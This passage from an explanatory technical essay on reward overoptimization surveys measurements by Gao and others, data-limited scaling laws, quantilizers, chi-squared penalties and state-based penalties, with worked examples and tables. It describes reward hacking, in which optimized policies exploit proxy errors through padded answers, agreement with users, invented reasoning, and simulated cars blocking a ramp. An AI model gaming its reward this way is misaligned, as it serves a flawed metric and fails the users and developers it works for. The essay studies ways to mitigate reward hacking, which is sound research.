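These measurements are reassuring about the two models, but Kwa and colleagues note several limits. A light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. Future rewards may also have heavier tails. Bounding the reward would prevent the problem but can introduce other errors. For instance, financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

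The independence assumption is the weakest part. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, utility is normal with variance 1, and the error is zero except when utility lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with variance 4. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of utility. Yet nearly all the very high scores go to outputs with a utility below 1, so raising the proxy further stops helping. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why reward training works as well as it does.

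### Measurements of overoptimization

Experiments had already shown that real errors are not so well behaved. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of the labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

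The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the proxy. They settled on the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to n = 60,000. If the errors were normal and independent of the gold score, the gold score would never have fallen, so the errors must have had some other form.

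In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score there. It affected the gold score much as stopping training early would. The Gibbs policy has, by definition, the highest proxy score for its divergence, but in this experiment that kind of efficiency had no measurable benefit for the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

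The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement learning formula to methods such as direct preference optimization, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padded answers, agreement with whatever the user believes, and invented reasoning among the typical symptoms.

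*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures how much optimization a given amount of data can support. It starts from a simple model in which the rewards of different replies are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. At temperature β, the Gibbs policy for the true reward then raises the average reward by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²). A divergence of K nats therefore gives a gain of σ√(2K), which is the most any policy can achieve at that divergence.

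The amount of comparison data also limits the achievable gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the best of 2M normal draws lies about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average. In this model, the data give no information about replies outside the comparisons. The achievable gain therefore grows like √(log M) or √K, whichever is smaller, and a divergence much above log M risks overoptimization.

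They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. One of their two methods approximates the Gibbs policy by reweighting 8,192 sampled replies per prompt by the exponential of the proxy reward. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the best gold score along each Gibbs family was nearly linear in √(log M), with an R² of 0.991. A linear fit in log M did almost as well, at 0.988, but a linear fit in M reached only 0.564. The first two fits differed more clearly for larger proxies. These results are good evidence that the growth is slow, but weaker evidence that it follows an exact square root.

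This suggests how a developer could choose β, which the arguments for MaxEnt don't determine. Setting K equal to log M gives β = σ/√(2 log M), or about 0.2σ for 300,000 comparisons. Ten times as much data would justify raising K by only 2.3 nats. But the rule depends on the normal model, and for 300,000 comparisons it would set K at 12.6 nats, beyond the tested range, which ended at about 9. Aouad and colleagues also leave human judges and actual policy training to future work.

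### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a rule that limits each output's probability directly. It ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q (the best tenth if q = 0.1), keeping the reference's proportions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, illustrates the danger of a wrong reward with an agent that must make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

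No output's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q. Suppose the true reward is the proxy minus some hidden cost that is never negative and averages at most k under the reference. The expected cost under the quantilizer is then at most k/q, so

E[true reward] ≥ E[proxy reward] − k/q

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no rule has a better guarantee when nothing else is known about the cost.

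In one example, the reference policy gives an ordinary answer about 90% of the time, a good one 10% of the time and a bad one once in a million. Their true rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 0. The proxy reward is correct for the first two answers but is 1 for the bad one.

| Rule | Probability of the bad answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.000001 | 0.530 | 0.530 |
| Gibbs, β = 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
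| Gibbs, β = 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.794 | 0.793 |
| Gibbs, β = 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.836 | 0.656 |
| Gibbs, β = 0.01 | 0.9998 | 1.000 | 0.0002 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.000001 | 1 | 1.000 | 0 |

As β falls, the Gibbs policy's true reward rises and then collapses, as in the experiments. This happens even though the reward it optimizes is bounded and wrong about only one answer in a million. The quantilizer also fails, but only when q is nearly as small as the bad answer's reference probability.

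KL divergence does not reflect the difference. The Gibbs policy at β = 0.05 is slightly closer to the reference than the quantilizer with q = 0.1 (2.15 nats against 2.30), but it gives the bad answer 53 times as often. If that answer caused 1,000 units of damage, the expected damage would be 0.53 under the Gibbs policy and 0.01 under the quantilizer.

The quantilizer is also a minimum relative entropy policy. It is the filtered model for the test "in the top fraction q", with a divergence of log(1/q). It protects the developer because it constrains the rank of outputs instead of their average reward. The reward's scale also stops mattering, since stretching the gaps between rewards doesn't change their order. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. It can only pick from its n draws, so it raises no output's probability by more than a factor of n.

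The guarantee depends on how the proxy errs. Carey shows that if the proxy can underrate outputs without limit but overrate them only by a fixed amount, either plain maximization or plain imitation has a better guarantee than quantilizing. If errors are unlimited in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee. The quantilizer also inherits the faults of its reference policy. To find a brilliant plan that the reference produces once in a trillion attempts, a developer would need q to be near one in a trillion, which could make a disaster up to about a trillion times more likely than under the reference policy.

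In Carey's experiments on three simple games with misleading rewards, quantilizers trained on human play beat agents that maximized the proxy reward. They clearly beat imitation only in a hopping task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in a car task and in video pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The trained quantilizers only approximated the quantilization rule, since they learned from a limited number of recorded games.

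For an agent that acts many times, the limit must apply to whole sequences of actions. Quantilizing each of 100 steps separately at q = 0.5 could make a particular sequence 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends quantilization to many-step decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

### Squared penalties

The squared penalty, which statisticians call a chi-squared divergence, also limits amplification. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add it to the KL penalty. Writing z for π(y)/π0(y), the optimum satisfies

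β(z + log z) = r(y) − k

where k is the same for every output. Since z averages 1 under the reference, some output has z ≤ 1, and so z + log z ≤ 1. No other output's reward is more than R higher, so z + log z is at most 1 + R/β everywhere. Whenever z is above 1, its logarithm is positive, so z itself is below 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, no probability rises more than elevenfold, compared with 22,000-fold for the Gibbs policy.

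The squared penalty also suits reward models that developers fit to samples from the reference, where the mean squared error ε² is small. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under a new policy is at most

ε √(Σ π(y)²/π0(y))

and the sum is one plus the chi-squared divergence (without the factor of one half in the penalty). Always giving the bad answer in the example costs 13.8 nats of KL divergence, but makes this sum a million. Even at β = 0.01, where the Gibbs policy almost always gives the bad answer, the squared penalty alone gives it only three times in 100,000 and earns a true reward of 0.800.

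Squared penalties violate Luce's axiom, but developers can still train on pairs of replies. Subtracting one reply's equation from the other's removes k, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues use this difference where direct preference optimization uses a log ratio. The ability to train on comparisons is therefore not a practical reason to prefer the KL divergence.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons, their method does nearly as well as any policy that the reference data cover well. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the trained model can represent the optimum. They say it is unclear how to choose β from data, and the best value depends on quantities the developer doesn't know.

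### Penalizing the states an agent reaches

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. They call it reward hacking when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference does. If the correlation is ρ, they prove that

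true gain ≥ (1/ρ)[proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]

where the gains are in standard deviations under the reference, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the situations and actions that occur under the two policies. With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the proxy gain must exceed 0.6 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true gain.

A high correlation between the proxy and the true reward gives little protection by itself. In the example with the bad answer, the correlation is above 0.9999. At β = 0.01, χ² is about a million, so the theorem allows the true reward to fall by 5.9 standard deviations, and it does fall that far.

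Penalizing actions and penalizing situations are equivalent for a single reply, but they can differ greatly for an agent because small changes in action add up. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward includes the price of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference in its actions, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

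They compared penalties in several environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and without a penalty the controlled cars blocked a motorway ramp to keep the main road fast. These are median true rewards, where higher is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
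| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | Same as on actions |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as on actions |

Penalizing states as well as actions made a large difference for insulin, where penalties on actions alone did no better than the reference. Replacing KL with chi-squared mattered much less. For the chatbot, the improvement was 0.13, while the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 between runs.

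The comparison also makes every penalty look better than it would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's weight using the true reward, which a developer cannot see. The penalty on states also needs an extra network to estimate how far the agent has strayed, whereas a KL penalty on actions needs only the probabilities the two models already compute. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that alternatives to the KL penalty have often appeared in one generation of models and disappeared in the next.
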